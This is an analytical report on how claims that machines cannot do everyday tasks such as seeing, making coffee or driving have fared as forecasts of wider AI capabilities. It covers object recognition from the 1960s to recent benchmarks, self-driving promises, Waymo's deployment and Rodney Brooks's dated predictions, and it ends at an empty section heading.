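# How reassurance based on hard everyday tasks has fared in forecasting AI capabilities

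## What is the argument from hard everyday tasks?

An everyday task is something most adults can do without special training, such as recognising an object, driving a car or folding clothes. For about sixty years, researchers, engineers and commentators have pointed to everyday tasks that machines could not do, and many have concluded that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was far off. Governments and companies that accept this inference, the reassurance argument, have less reason to prepare early for machines that can do scientific research or help people cause large-scale harm.

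Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, gave a short version of the argument in 2007. When an interviewer asked him whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, he said it was coming very slowly. He said the human walk was still almost impossible to copy, and that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". In *The robot coffee test*, Gunz (2026) told investors that whether a robot could make coffee was still worth asking, and remarked that a person can work an unfamiliar coffee machine without trouble.

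AI made progress with language before robots could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took it as common knowledge that large language models (programs that learn to predict text) could pass the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers. LeCun is no enthusiast for such models, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* shows. Even if robots take decades more to master the coffee task, it was a poor guide to how soon other AI capabilities would arrive.

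### The steps of the argument

Few people who argue this way set out every step. In full, the argument runs:

1. Machines cannot do a certain everyday task today.
2. They will not be able to do it for a long time. (This is the task claim.)
3. Machines will master tasks in roughly the order in which people find them easy. (This is the ordering assumption.)
4. People find advanced or dangerous work, such as original research or breaking into secure computer networks, much harder than the everyday task.

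Conclusion: machines will not do the advanced or dangerous work for a long time either. (This is the wider inference.)

The argument depends on the ordering assumption. Without it, the other premises show only that an everyday task is far off and that people find some advanced work hard, not that the advanced work is also far off. Wozniak left the assumption out, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention. It roughly holds for people. A ten-year-old who cannot yet fill a dishwasher will not pass the bar exam next month, and teachers see children acquire skills in a fairly regular order. But experience with children does not show whether machines acquire skills in the same order, which is an empirical question.

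The task claim also needs support. A machine's failure today shows that nobody has solved the problem yet, but not how long a solution will take. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of object recognition. Performance improved sharply around 2012 and 2013 with deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), although researchers had established most of the scientific ideas behind it in the 1980s. The poor results of 2010 were therefore a bad guide to how soon object recognition would improve.

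LeCun's version is more careful than Wozniak's and relies on different reasoning. He told Fridman that a ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, but no AI system can. He attributed this to language models having little or no grasp of the physical world, no lasting memory, and only primitive reasoning and planning. He thought text alone would not supply these abilities. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, some fifty times the text used to train a large model. Because human-level AI needs all these abilities working together, he expected it to take "at least a decade and probably much more".

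This argument requires the everyday task and the advanced capability to depend on the same missing part, a claim that can be examined case by case. It does not require machines to follow the human order of difficulty. Much also depends on what "human-level" means. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes human-level AI as having all the capabilities of humans. On that definition, his conclusion is almost trivially safe. A system that cannot load a dishwasher lacks a human capability, so human-level AI cannot arrive before dishwasher-loading does. But the definition also makes his conclusion less useful to someone worried about one particular capability, since a machine could, for example, find flaws in banking software while still being unable to clear a table.

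### One observation, two opposite conclusions

Researchers had reason to doubt the ordering assumption long before language models existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known reason in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to bring computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. Later writers named this observation Moravec's paradox.

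*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the observations behind the argument. When laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, programs for pure reasoning already performed about as well as college freshmen. But even the best programs for controlling a robot arm needed hours to locate and lift a handful of blocks, and often failed completely, where a six-month-old child would have done much better. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but a person had to type in the moves, and the only machine roboticists could offer for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal to a person at chess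 or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

Marvin Minsky of MIT had learned the same lesson from trying to build a robot that could stack blocks. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to make one from a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Even a rule too obvious for most adults to mention, that you don't make a tower taller by taking blocks out of it, gave them trouble. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," Minsky wrote in 1986. He concluded that we cannot trust our offhand judgments about which of the things we do are simple. If he was right, the ordering assumption has a weak foundation, because it relies on an offhand ranking of tasks from easy to hard.

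Researchers still dispute why the mismatch exists and how general it is, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from it. LeCun, who cites Moravec, argues that human-level AI is far off because capable robots are. He has also applied this argument to safety. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that in May 2024 he answered a call for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI by saying that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

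The other conclusion is that machines may reason well long before robots can handle everyday physical tasks. If machines find thinking easier than moving, they could do much of people's intellectual work while remaining unable to do kitchen work. Moravec leaned toward this view. In his 1991 timetable, he expected robots to develop in four stages between 2000 and 2040, from a machine with the brainpower of a reptile to one that could reason about its surroundings. He expected conventional reasoning programs to go from matching people in some areas to being "quite superhuman" over the same decades. He did not find the slow progress of robots reassuring, and in 1988 he had forecast human-like ones within fifty years.

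Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turned this second reading into a forecast about jobs. Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He called the picture speculative. If it is right, machines could be doing most AI research while households still rely on human plumbers, so the absence of robot plumbers would not indicate how soon that would happen.

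Moravec observed a gap between two kinds of skill at a particular time, which alone supports neither conclusion. LeCun also assumes that serious reasoning depends on understanding the physical world, and therefore that machines cannot go much further until the gap closes. Erdil instead assumes that reasoning can keep improving while the gap remains. Narayanan rejects both uses of the paradox, which he thinks has led to alarmism about superhuman reasoning and false comfort about robotics.

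### Two scores for each claim

The reassurance argument makes a claim about a task and draws a wider inference from it, so the two need to be judged separately. Suppose an engineer in 1971 watches a robot fumble with blocks and predicts that, for twenty years, no machine will reliably pick up a chess piece or challenge a strong chess player. By Moravec's account of 1991, the engineer was right about picking up the piece but wrong about playing the game.

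A sceptic can also be wrong about the task but right that human-level AI is further away. In the 1980s some computer scientists described certain problems as "AI-complete", meaning that whoever solved one of them could solve all the rest, and computer vision was a common example. A sceptic who said in 2005 that object recognition was decades away, and human-level AI further still, would have been proved wrong about recognition within ten years, but human-level AI did not follow soon after.

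This report therefore scores each claim on whether the everyday task was as far off as the speaker said. If the speaker also inferred that the other capabilities would not arrive before that task, the claim gets a second score for whether that was right. Someone who says only that robots will not fold shirts soon gets just the first score, because it would be unfair to attribute a wider inference to them and then mark it wrong.

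Scoring a forecast requires knowing what the person said, when, and with what date or degree of confidence, because these determine what would prove it wrong. Wozniak's "never" is wrong as soon as a robot does the job. LeCun's "at least a decade", from March 2024, could be proved wrong at any time before March 2034 but can't be confirmed until then. An optimistic forecast is wrong if its date passes without the predicted capability. Moravec expected the first universal robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought that some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In 2024 LeCun still listed domestic robots among the things that nobody knew how to build, so Moravec's date was wrong by well over a decade.

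The verdict on a forecast also depends on what counts as doing the task. A demonstration means that a machine has done it once, perhaps under friendly conditions. Reliability means that it does the task nearly every time. Deployment means that people pay for the result or use it daily. A machine can reach these levels years apart. Moravec complained in 1991 that one fashionable method after another had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. His list of fads included neural nets, which transformed object recognition two decades later, so a disappointing record at one time doesn't prove that a method will always fail. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years before *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* described the public as only now becoming aware of them. Where a speaker did not say which level they meant, the fair approach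 is to date each level separately and state which one the verdict rests on.

It can be unclear what the task requires. In October 2024, LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, "but we still don't have level-5 automation" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions a human driver could manage. The remark contains one claim about where a car can drive and another about how little practice it needs to learn. A driverless taxi that serves a single city after years of training refutes neither, although it does refute the simpler claim that machines cannot drive. Making coffee raises a similar problem, because a robot that works one familiar machine has not shown transfer, meaning success with objects, rooms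 or tasks outside its training.

Some claims are too vague to score because no particular date would contradict them. Examples are Wozniak's "very slowly" and LeCun's expectation, in his conversation with Manyika, that AI will remain a tool for scientists "for a long time". A scorer who read "a long time" as ten years or as thirty would be choosing the verdict. Such claims can be recorded without a score, as evidence of what people believed. If a vague claim names a definite task, one can still report when machines first did it.

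### Why famous failures give no failure rate

People remember failed claims more than correct ones, because a confident "never" that turns out wrong makes a good story and gets repeated for decades. If an engineer had said in 1991 that no robot would cook dinner in ordinary homes by 2010, he would have been right, but nobody would quote him now.

The effect on a collection of such claims can be large. Suppose 20 out of 100 claims failed. If half of the failures become famous but only one in twenty of the correct claims does, the collection will hold 10 failures and 4 successes. Its failure rate will be 71%, although the true rate was 20%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so we can't correct for them.

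Sceptics also cite failed forecasts. LeCun told Fridman that for 12 to 15 years he had heard people announce that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) was just around the corner, and that they had been "systematically wrong". The examples used in the reassurance argument also change as machines improve. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as a hard problem that illustrated Moravec's paradox, and that they stopped after the breakthrough. The everyday tasks cited at any given time are thus mostly ones that machines still fail at, so the argument seems never to have been wrong to a newcomer who looks only at the current examples.

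A collection of documented claims is still useful for narrower purposes. One clear case in which an advanced capability came before an easy one shows that the ordering assumption is not a general law, and several cases can show where such claims tend to go wrong. Estimating how often they go wrong requires forecasts collected before anyone knew the outcomes and kept whether or not they turned out right.

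## What became of the claims that machines could not see?

Recognising objects by sight has one of the longest records of any everyday task in AI, and it begins with an overly optimistic plan. In *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), Seymour Papert of MIT planned for a group of summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a list. In July the programs would handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August they would move on to cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

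Papert's plan was more modest than in popular retellings, which have MIT giving students the whole of vision as a summer job, but it was still far too optimistic. The robots that Moravec described were still struggling with a few blocks in the early 1970s, though Papert had planned to cover blocks in the first month. Papert didn't use his forecast to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so there is no wider inference to score.

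### Dreyfus's case against machine recognition

Seven months before Papert's memo, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued almost the opposite. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he collected promises that researchers had failed to keep. In 1957 one of them expected that a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the best estimates were that a reliable print reader was five years away. In 1963 a specialist still expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

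The programs of the time recognised a letter by checking for traits, such as a loop or a straight edge, which programmers had usually chosen. Dreyfus thought that people recognised patterns differently. They can recognise a pattern that is tilted, broken or partly hidden, and they use so many small cues that a program checking each one would soon face an unmanageable search. Some cues depend on their surroundings, as when a person's eyes look distinctive only in the whole face. The members of a group may not all share a trait. Someone can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without being able to list what all Cézannes have in common.

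Dreyfus drew both parts of a reassurance argument from this. He classed the recognition of varied and distorted patterns among activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He also wrote, more plainly than most sceptics have, that further progress in game playing, problem solving and translation had to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition.

He was more careful about the task in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). As long as recognition depended on a limited set of features, he wrote, it had "gone about as far as it can go". He could cite Murray Eden, a leading researcher on pattern recognition, who had conceded in 1968 that the successful methods sorted the patterns their designers had in mind and probably no others.

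Dreyfus also argued in the book that what we expect shapes what we see, and that we have such expectations because we have bodies that move about and handle things. A person who takes an apple for wax will see the haze on it as dust, while a person who takes it for fresh fruit will see moisture. Dreyfus had already noticed the pattern later named after Moravec, as had Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon concluded that machines would think flexibly long before they could see or move flexibly. Dreyfus replied that abstract thought might depend on perception and movement, which is close to LeCun's reasoning today.

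On object recognition, Dreyfus was a better guide than Papert for more than forty years. Someone who predicted in 1965 that machines would not be able to name ordinary objects in ordinary photographs would still have been right in 1995. But Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers, which now run programs that recognise objects. He was also too pessimistic about speech. In 1972 he thought further progress towards a machine that could type whatever people said to it was unlikely, but dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997.

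In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus described his target as AI made of facts and rules, and he welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples. That description fits most of his reasoning. However, his 1965 verdict covered digital computers in general, and a reader at the time could not have known that a learning program on the same hardware would be an exception.

Dreyfus's wider inference was partly right, in that some activities did share an obstacle with vision, but chess was not one of them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without needing advances in pattern recognition. It relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of moves, an approach Dreyfus had thought inadequate. Go and translation fit his view better. Programs beat the best Go players only from 2016, using the kind of network that had by then transformed image recognition, and machine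 translation improved sharply with neural networks at about the same time.

### Cats and dogs

*Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007), a paper from Microsoft Research, proposed a test to separate people from programs on websites, in which the user picks out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. The test relied on the weakness of machine vision. People got all twelve right 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. Jeremy Elson told The Spokesman-Review that people could do this "far better than computers".

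He was right about the machines of 2007, but experts had greatly underestimated what programs could do. The organisers of a later contest recalled an informal poll in which computer vision researchers thought that, without a major advance, a program would struggle to classify more than 60% of the photographs correctly (guessing gives 50%).

*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (Golle, 2008) reported 82.7% accuracy at telling cats from dogs, about five months after the Microsoft group presented its test. Philippe Golle used support-vector machines, an established method for sorting examples into two classes, and trained them on the colours and textures in the pictures. He did much better than the experts expected without solving vision in general, because cats and dogs differ on average in ways that a fairly simple program can measure.

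His program still misclassified about one photograph in six. In 2013 Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, turned the photographs into a benchmark. BigDATAwire (2013) quoted the organisers as wanting to compare the latest methods, including deep learning. Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun, won in early 2014 with 98.9% correct (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014). He used a deep learning library he had written during his doctorate.

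The gap between 99.6% for people and 98.9% for the program is larger than it looks, because the human figure counts a set of twelve photographs as one attempt. If errors are independent, the human figure implies about one mistake in 3,000 photographs, while Sermanet's program made about one in 90. People remained ahead, but the task no longer reliably separated them from machines. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* reports that engineers later matched the 98.9% with less than 24 minutes of computing, although they tested on photographs they had set aside themselves and not on the contest's own test set.

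The claim about 60% accuracy failed almost as soon as the test was public, but the looser claim that people were far better than machines at the task held for about six years. Neither Elson's group nor the experts in the poll argued that other kinds of AI would have to wait until machines could tell cats from dogs, so this report does not score them on that wider claim.

### What changed in 2012

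Between Golle's result and Sermanet's, researchers found a much better way to recognise images. The clearest evidence came from an annual contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses at the main object in each new photograph, and the contest counted an error if all five were wrong.

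In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which relied on features that people had designed.

A network of this kind processes a picture in layers. *Helping robots see the big picture* gives the example of a photograph of a dog. The first layer picks out edges between light and dark areas, and each later layer combines what it receives into more complex features, until the last determines whether the picture shows a dog. The network learns these features instead of having programmers write them. After each batch of labelled examples, training adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce its mistakes. Learning features this way removed a limitation that Dreyfus had emphasised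 in 1965, when he quoted two researchers' complaint that no program could generate its own tests for telling patterns apart.

LeCun had worked on such networks in the 1980s. In *Helping robots see the big picture*, he says they made little headway then because "we just did not have the computers that we needed", and researchers also lacked the data. A network needs a vast number of labelled pictures to learn what dogs in general look like, and ImageNet supplied them. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, provided the speed by carrying out many simple calculations at once. The Toronto group trained AlexNet on two of them in about a week. AlexNet's depth also mattered. It had eight layers of adjustable connections, and it did worse when its designers removed any one of the middle layers.

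These ingredients depended on one another. A deep network trained on only a few thousand pictures tends to memorise them, and a million pictures are of little use if a computer would need years to process them. This helps explain why the slow progress before 2012 was such a poor guide to later progress.

By 2015 the best ImageNet entry had an error rate of about 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had measured his own error rate on the same task at about 5%, partly because it requires telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. The comparison covers only labels for single photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well machines can follow a busy street, as a self-driving car must.

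### Two doubts that came after the breakthrough

Karpathy had been gloomy about the field only a few weeks after AlexNet's result. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. To understand why the picture is funny, he argued, a machine would need to work out that:

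- several people are standing in a hallway;
- three mirrors make some of them appear more than once;
- one of them is Obama, whose face takes up only a few pixels;
- a man is standing on a scale, although the scale is hard to make out;
- Obama's foot is on the edge of the scale;
- pressing on a scale makes it show too high a weight;
- the man does not know that Obama is doing this;
- people are sensitive about their weight, so the reading will soon confuse him;
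- the people in the background foresee his confusion and find it funny; and
- a president is an unlikely person to play this trick, which makes it funnier.

Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task. He thought crucial pieces were missing, though he had heard people argue that more images, video and perhaps text, with a cleverer learning algorithm, would be enough. He wrote that machines might even need bodies and years of experience in the world, a view close to Dreyfus's.

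Since about 2023, general-purpose models that accept both images and text have been able to explain the joke in the photograph. They gained this ability largely through the approach he doubted, training on far more pictures and text, without bodies.

The photograph is now a weak test, however, because models may have learned the explanation of its joke from the caption or from Karpathy's own list, both of which have been online for more than a decade. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reprints the caption, which says that Obama "jokingly puts his toe on the scale" as a member of his staff weighs himself. (It also places the scene in a volleyball locker room, not the hallway Karpathy described.) In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed how much familiarity can matter by asking leading models to count features in altered pictures of well-known things, such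 as an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe. The models averaged about 17% correct and usually gave the answer that would have been right for the original. A fair repeat of Karpathy's test would need a new photograph with a joke that nobody has explained in print.

Karpathy gave no date, so his "very, very far" cannot be scored, but machines could explain this particular picture about eleven years later. He did not argue that other capabilities would have to come after this one. The closest he came to a wider claim was suggesting that machines might need bodies, though they turned out not to need bodies to explain this photograph, at least.

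The second doubt came from a joke in Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd* in September 2014. A programmer working on a photo app says she can check whether the user is in a national park in a few hours, but she asks for a research team and five years to check whether the picture shows a bird. Lynch, in *Park or Bird?*, describes the comic's point as the confusing difference between a simple task for a computer and an extremely hard one.

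Weeks later the photo-sharing site Flickr released a web page that could tell whether a photograph was taken in a park and whether it showed a bird. Its engineers explained that they "already had the technology in place". They had spent about a year teaching deep networks to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing, and the networks recognised birds well. To check for the park, the page needed only the location stored with the photograph.

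The five-year estimate was already wrong as a forecast when the comic appeared in September 2014. It is more accurate as a description of the past, since about five years of work by many researchers separated ImageNet's first release in 2009 from Flickr's page. Munroe was right that people without technical training could not guess which request was harder. But the example he chose had just stopped being hard, and although he was well informed, he either had not noticed or had ignored this for the sake of the joke. The comic is not about other kinds of AI.

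### Simple things that models still misread

Models that could name objects still did poorly on some visual tasks that people find trivial. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models seven such tasks, including counting how many times two lines cross and saying whether two circles overlap. On average the models got less than 60% right. These tasks require exact attention to position, which a model can lack and still describe a photograph well.

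Reading analogue clocks has remained difficult for AI models. In September 2025 Alek Safar published ClockBench, a set of 180 clocks with specially made faces. People read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of eleven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best model at about 50%, still well below people but a large gain in well under a year. Newer models have appeared since, so that score may be out of date.

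A sceptic who said in September 2025 that models could not read clocks reliably was right, but would have been wrong to infer that advanced mathematics must be further off. Two months earlier, an advanced version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

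## What became of the claims that machines could not drive?

Besides recognising objects, a driver must judge speeds and distances, guess what other people are about to do, and act on the guess within a second or two. In 2004 two well-informed sceptics found it hard to imagine a computer doing this in traffic. About a decade later, company executives were promising it within two to five years, but both the doubts and the promises turned out to predict poorly what happened.

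### The left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2004) asked which tasks people would continue to do better than computers. One of their examples was a left turn across oncoming traffic, which they said involved so many factors that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a driver's behaviour. Frey and Osborne (2013) later quoted that sentence in *The Future of Employment*.

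*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005) argued that a computer can take over a task if it can get the necessary information in a usable form and if someone can express the processing as rules. It argued that a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic met neither condition. The driver relies on what he sees and hears from the street and on the feel of the brake pedal and steering wheel, which is hard to represent in a computer. He also can't say exactly how he decides when to go, just as a parent can't explain to a child how to stay upright on a bicycle.

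Levy and Murnane's "rules" included machine learning, meaning statistical models and neural networks fitted to past cases, such as software that estimates whether a borrower will default. They thought these methods could not handle the left turn either, and grouped it with writing a legal brief. But they said only that such tasks were out of reach "at least today", so there is no predicted date to check, and they did not argue that other kinds of AI would have to wait until machines could drive.

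The first big public test supported these claims. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. The route was 142 miles long, according to Sohn's *Robots on the Road, Again*. None of the 15 finalists completed it, and the best got a little over seven miles. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that five of 23 vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course nineteen months later. The winner, from Stanford, averaged about 19 miles an hour, finishing in 6 hours and 53 minutes according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*.

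The desert had no oncoming traffic, so neither race tested the left turn. DARPA's next contest, in November 2007, came closer to testing it because the vehicles drove among other robots and human drivers on the streets of a closed air base. Six vehicles finished.

Google started its own project in 2009 and announced in October 2010 that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne set this announcement against the 2004 sentence to show how quickly the technology had advanced. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person still sat at the wheel of Google's cars. Levy and Murnane pointed this out in *Dancing with Robots* (2013), and added that the cars relied on hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads. Their new example was a softball rolling into the street. A laser sensor detects a small object that poses little danger, but an experienced driver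 brakes because a child may be running after it.

Engineers eventually met both of Levy and Murnane's conditions without writing down what drivers know. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Neural networks trained on recorded driving identify vehicles and people and predict where each may go in the next few seconds. The car looks for a path that stays clear of them.

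Left turns remained hard for years. In April 2017 John Leonard, who works on self-driving vehicles at MIT, still ranked them near the top of his list of challenges, according to Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* (2017). *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* describes vans in Chandler, Arizona, hesitating so long at one junction that several neighbours said they hated the vans. At the time, the vans rarely ran without a safety driver.

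### Promises that missed their dates

By then, executives had promised far more than hesitant vans in one suburb.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla opened its first taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Mark Fields of Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in taxi services by 2021 | Ford never launched it, and closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
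| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still provided nearly all rides in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

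General Motors was about three years late. Musk's first forecast missed by more than seven years, even counting a taxi with an employee inside, which is not complete autonomy.

All these speakers had something to sell, and investors were eager. *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on automated trucking, reports that private investors put about $5 billion into self-driving companies in the second quarter of 2018, more than in the previous four years combined. The chapter also describes a 2016 showcase in which a truck drove itself 120 miles across Colorado with 50,000 cans of beer. It had a safety driver on board and an escort of four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks, an arrangement no brewery could pay for every day.

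Accidents slowed the companies further. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state banned Uber from testing there. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car hit her. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and gave up on it in December 2024.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo began offering driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not always open a new city to everyone at once. It admitted riders gradually in San Diego and Tampa from September, then announced on October 14 in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in those cities or San Antonio could use the app.

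Waymo, the most successful American company, reported 15 million trips for 2025. It doesn't publish fleet sizes, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) draws on Bloomberg's attempt to work them out. If the figure in its title is about right, Waymo was making roughly 130,000 trips a day. That is about an eighth of the company's target from March 2018, when it announced an order of up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day within a few years. Driverless taxis are also in regular use in China, where Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025.

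The safety figures are good, although most come from Waymo or its partners. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. In a 2025 paper, they reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which include left-turn crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

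These studies are too small to show whether the cars kill fewer people. American drivers average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one death in 57 million miles. News coverage doesn't settle the question either. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* lists robotaxi mistakes that made headlines, including driving past a stopped school bus, and notes that people have come to accept a huge toll from human drivers.

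The cars also depend on people whom passengers never see. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks describes a 2026 ride in San Francisco that did not get him to his house, even after more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, describes three groups of helpers. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

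This arrangement failed on December 20, 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. In May 2026 the company also pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents.

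It is unclear whether Waymo can pay for itself. The Alphabet division that includes it took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other ventures, so Waymo's own loss may be smaller.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks had warned against the enthusiasm early. In September 2017 Brooks (2017) cited a rule named after the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Four months later, on January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most took the form "no earlier than". These are some of the lines on driving:

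| Event | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, unless the Phoenix suburbs count, where Waymo opened in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right: Waymo served five in 2025 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Still open, but Brooks has already marked it right |
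| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Disputed |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city has done it, and Brooks now doubts the 2031 date |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well overall, though they had been slightly too optimistic. His taxi predictions were far closer than the executives'. In his mid-2026 review he marked his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, because he could not see Waymo going from about ten cities to 50 in a single year. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, more than he expected, but it would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

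Brooks's 2032 prediction is harder to defend. Since June 2024, anyone in San Francisco has been able to order a Waymo between addresses of their choice, which looks very like the service he thought would not arrive before 2032. Brooks replies that companies had promised cars that drove themselves, and that cars with remote helpers fall short of that. He has a point, but he agreed to count such cars for his 50-city prediction. If he counted them here too, his best remaining defence would be that they don't always stop where the passenger asked.

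"No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than they look, because they fail only if the event happens before the stated date. If it never happens, the prediction still counts as correct. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2040" for everything would score well for years while telling people little about when to prepare.

### Why does a teenager need only 20 hours?

LeCun's remark that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours concerns how people and machines learn. Google's cars had covered 140,000 miles by October 2010. Even at an average of 50 miles an hour, that is 2,800 hours of driving, 140 times the teenager's practice, and the cars still needed a person at the wheel. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already knows how the physical world behaves, so she can foresee that driving off a cliff is dangerous without trying it.

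Fortune (2015) reported that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan had compared driverless cars with teenage drivers and found that practice in good conditions would not make the cars better in rough ones. The magazine added that machine learning could change that.

The contrast is real, but the teenager had already learned most of what driving requires from 17 years of seeing and moving. A fairer comparison would set the car's whole training against those years plus the 20 hours at the wheel. The teenager is also not a very good driver after those 20 hours. American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over.

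We also can't infer from machines' inefficient learning how soon they will do a task well. If three million Americans learn to drive in a year, they practise for 60 million hours in total, and the next year's learners have to start from scratch, whereas a company can train one system and copy it into thousands of cars. A company with enough money and data can therefore use a very inefficient training process.

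LeCun was right in October 2024 that level-5 cars did not exist, and Waymo's cars, which operate only in limited areas, are still well short of that standard. His argument gives good reason to expect trouble in places and weather unlike those in the training data, but much less in a mapped city where the cars have driven for years.

### From first demonstration to daily use

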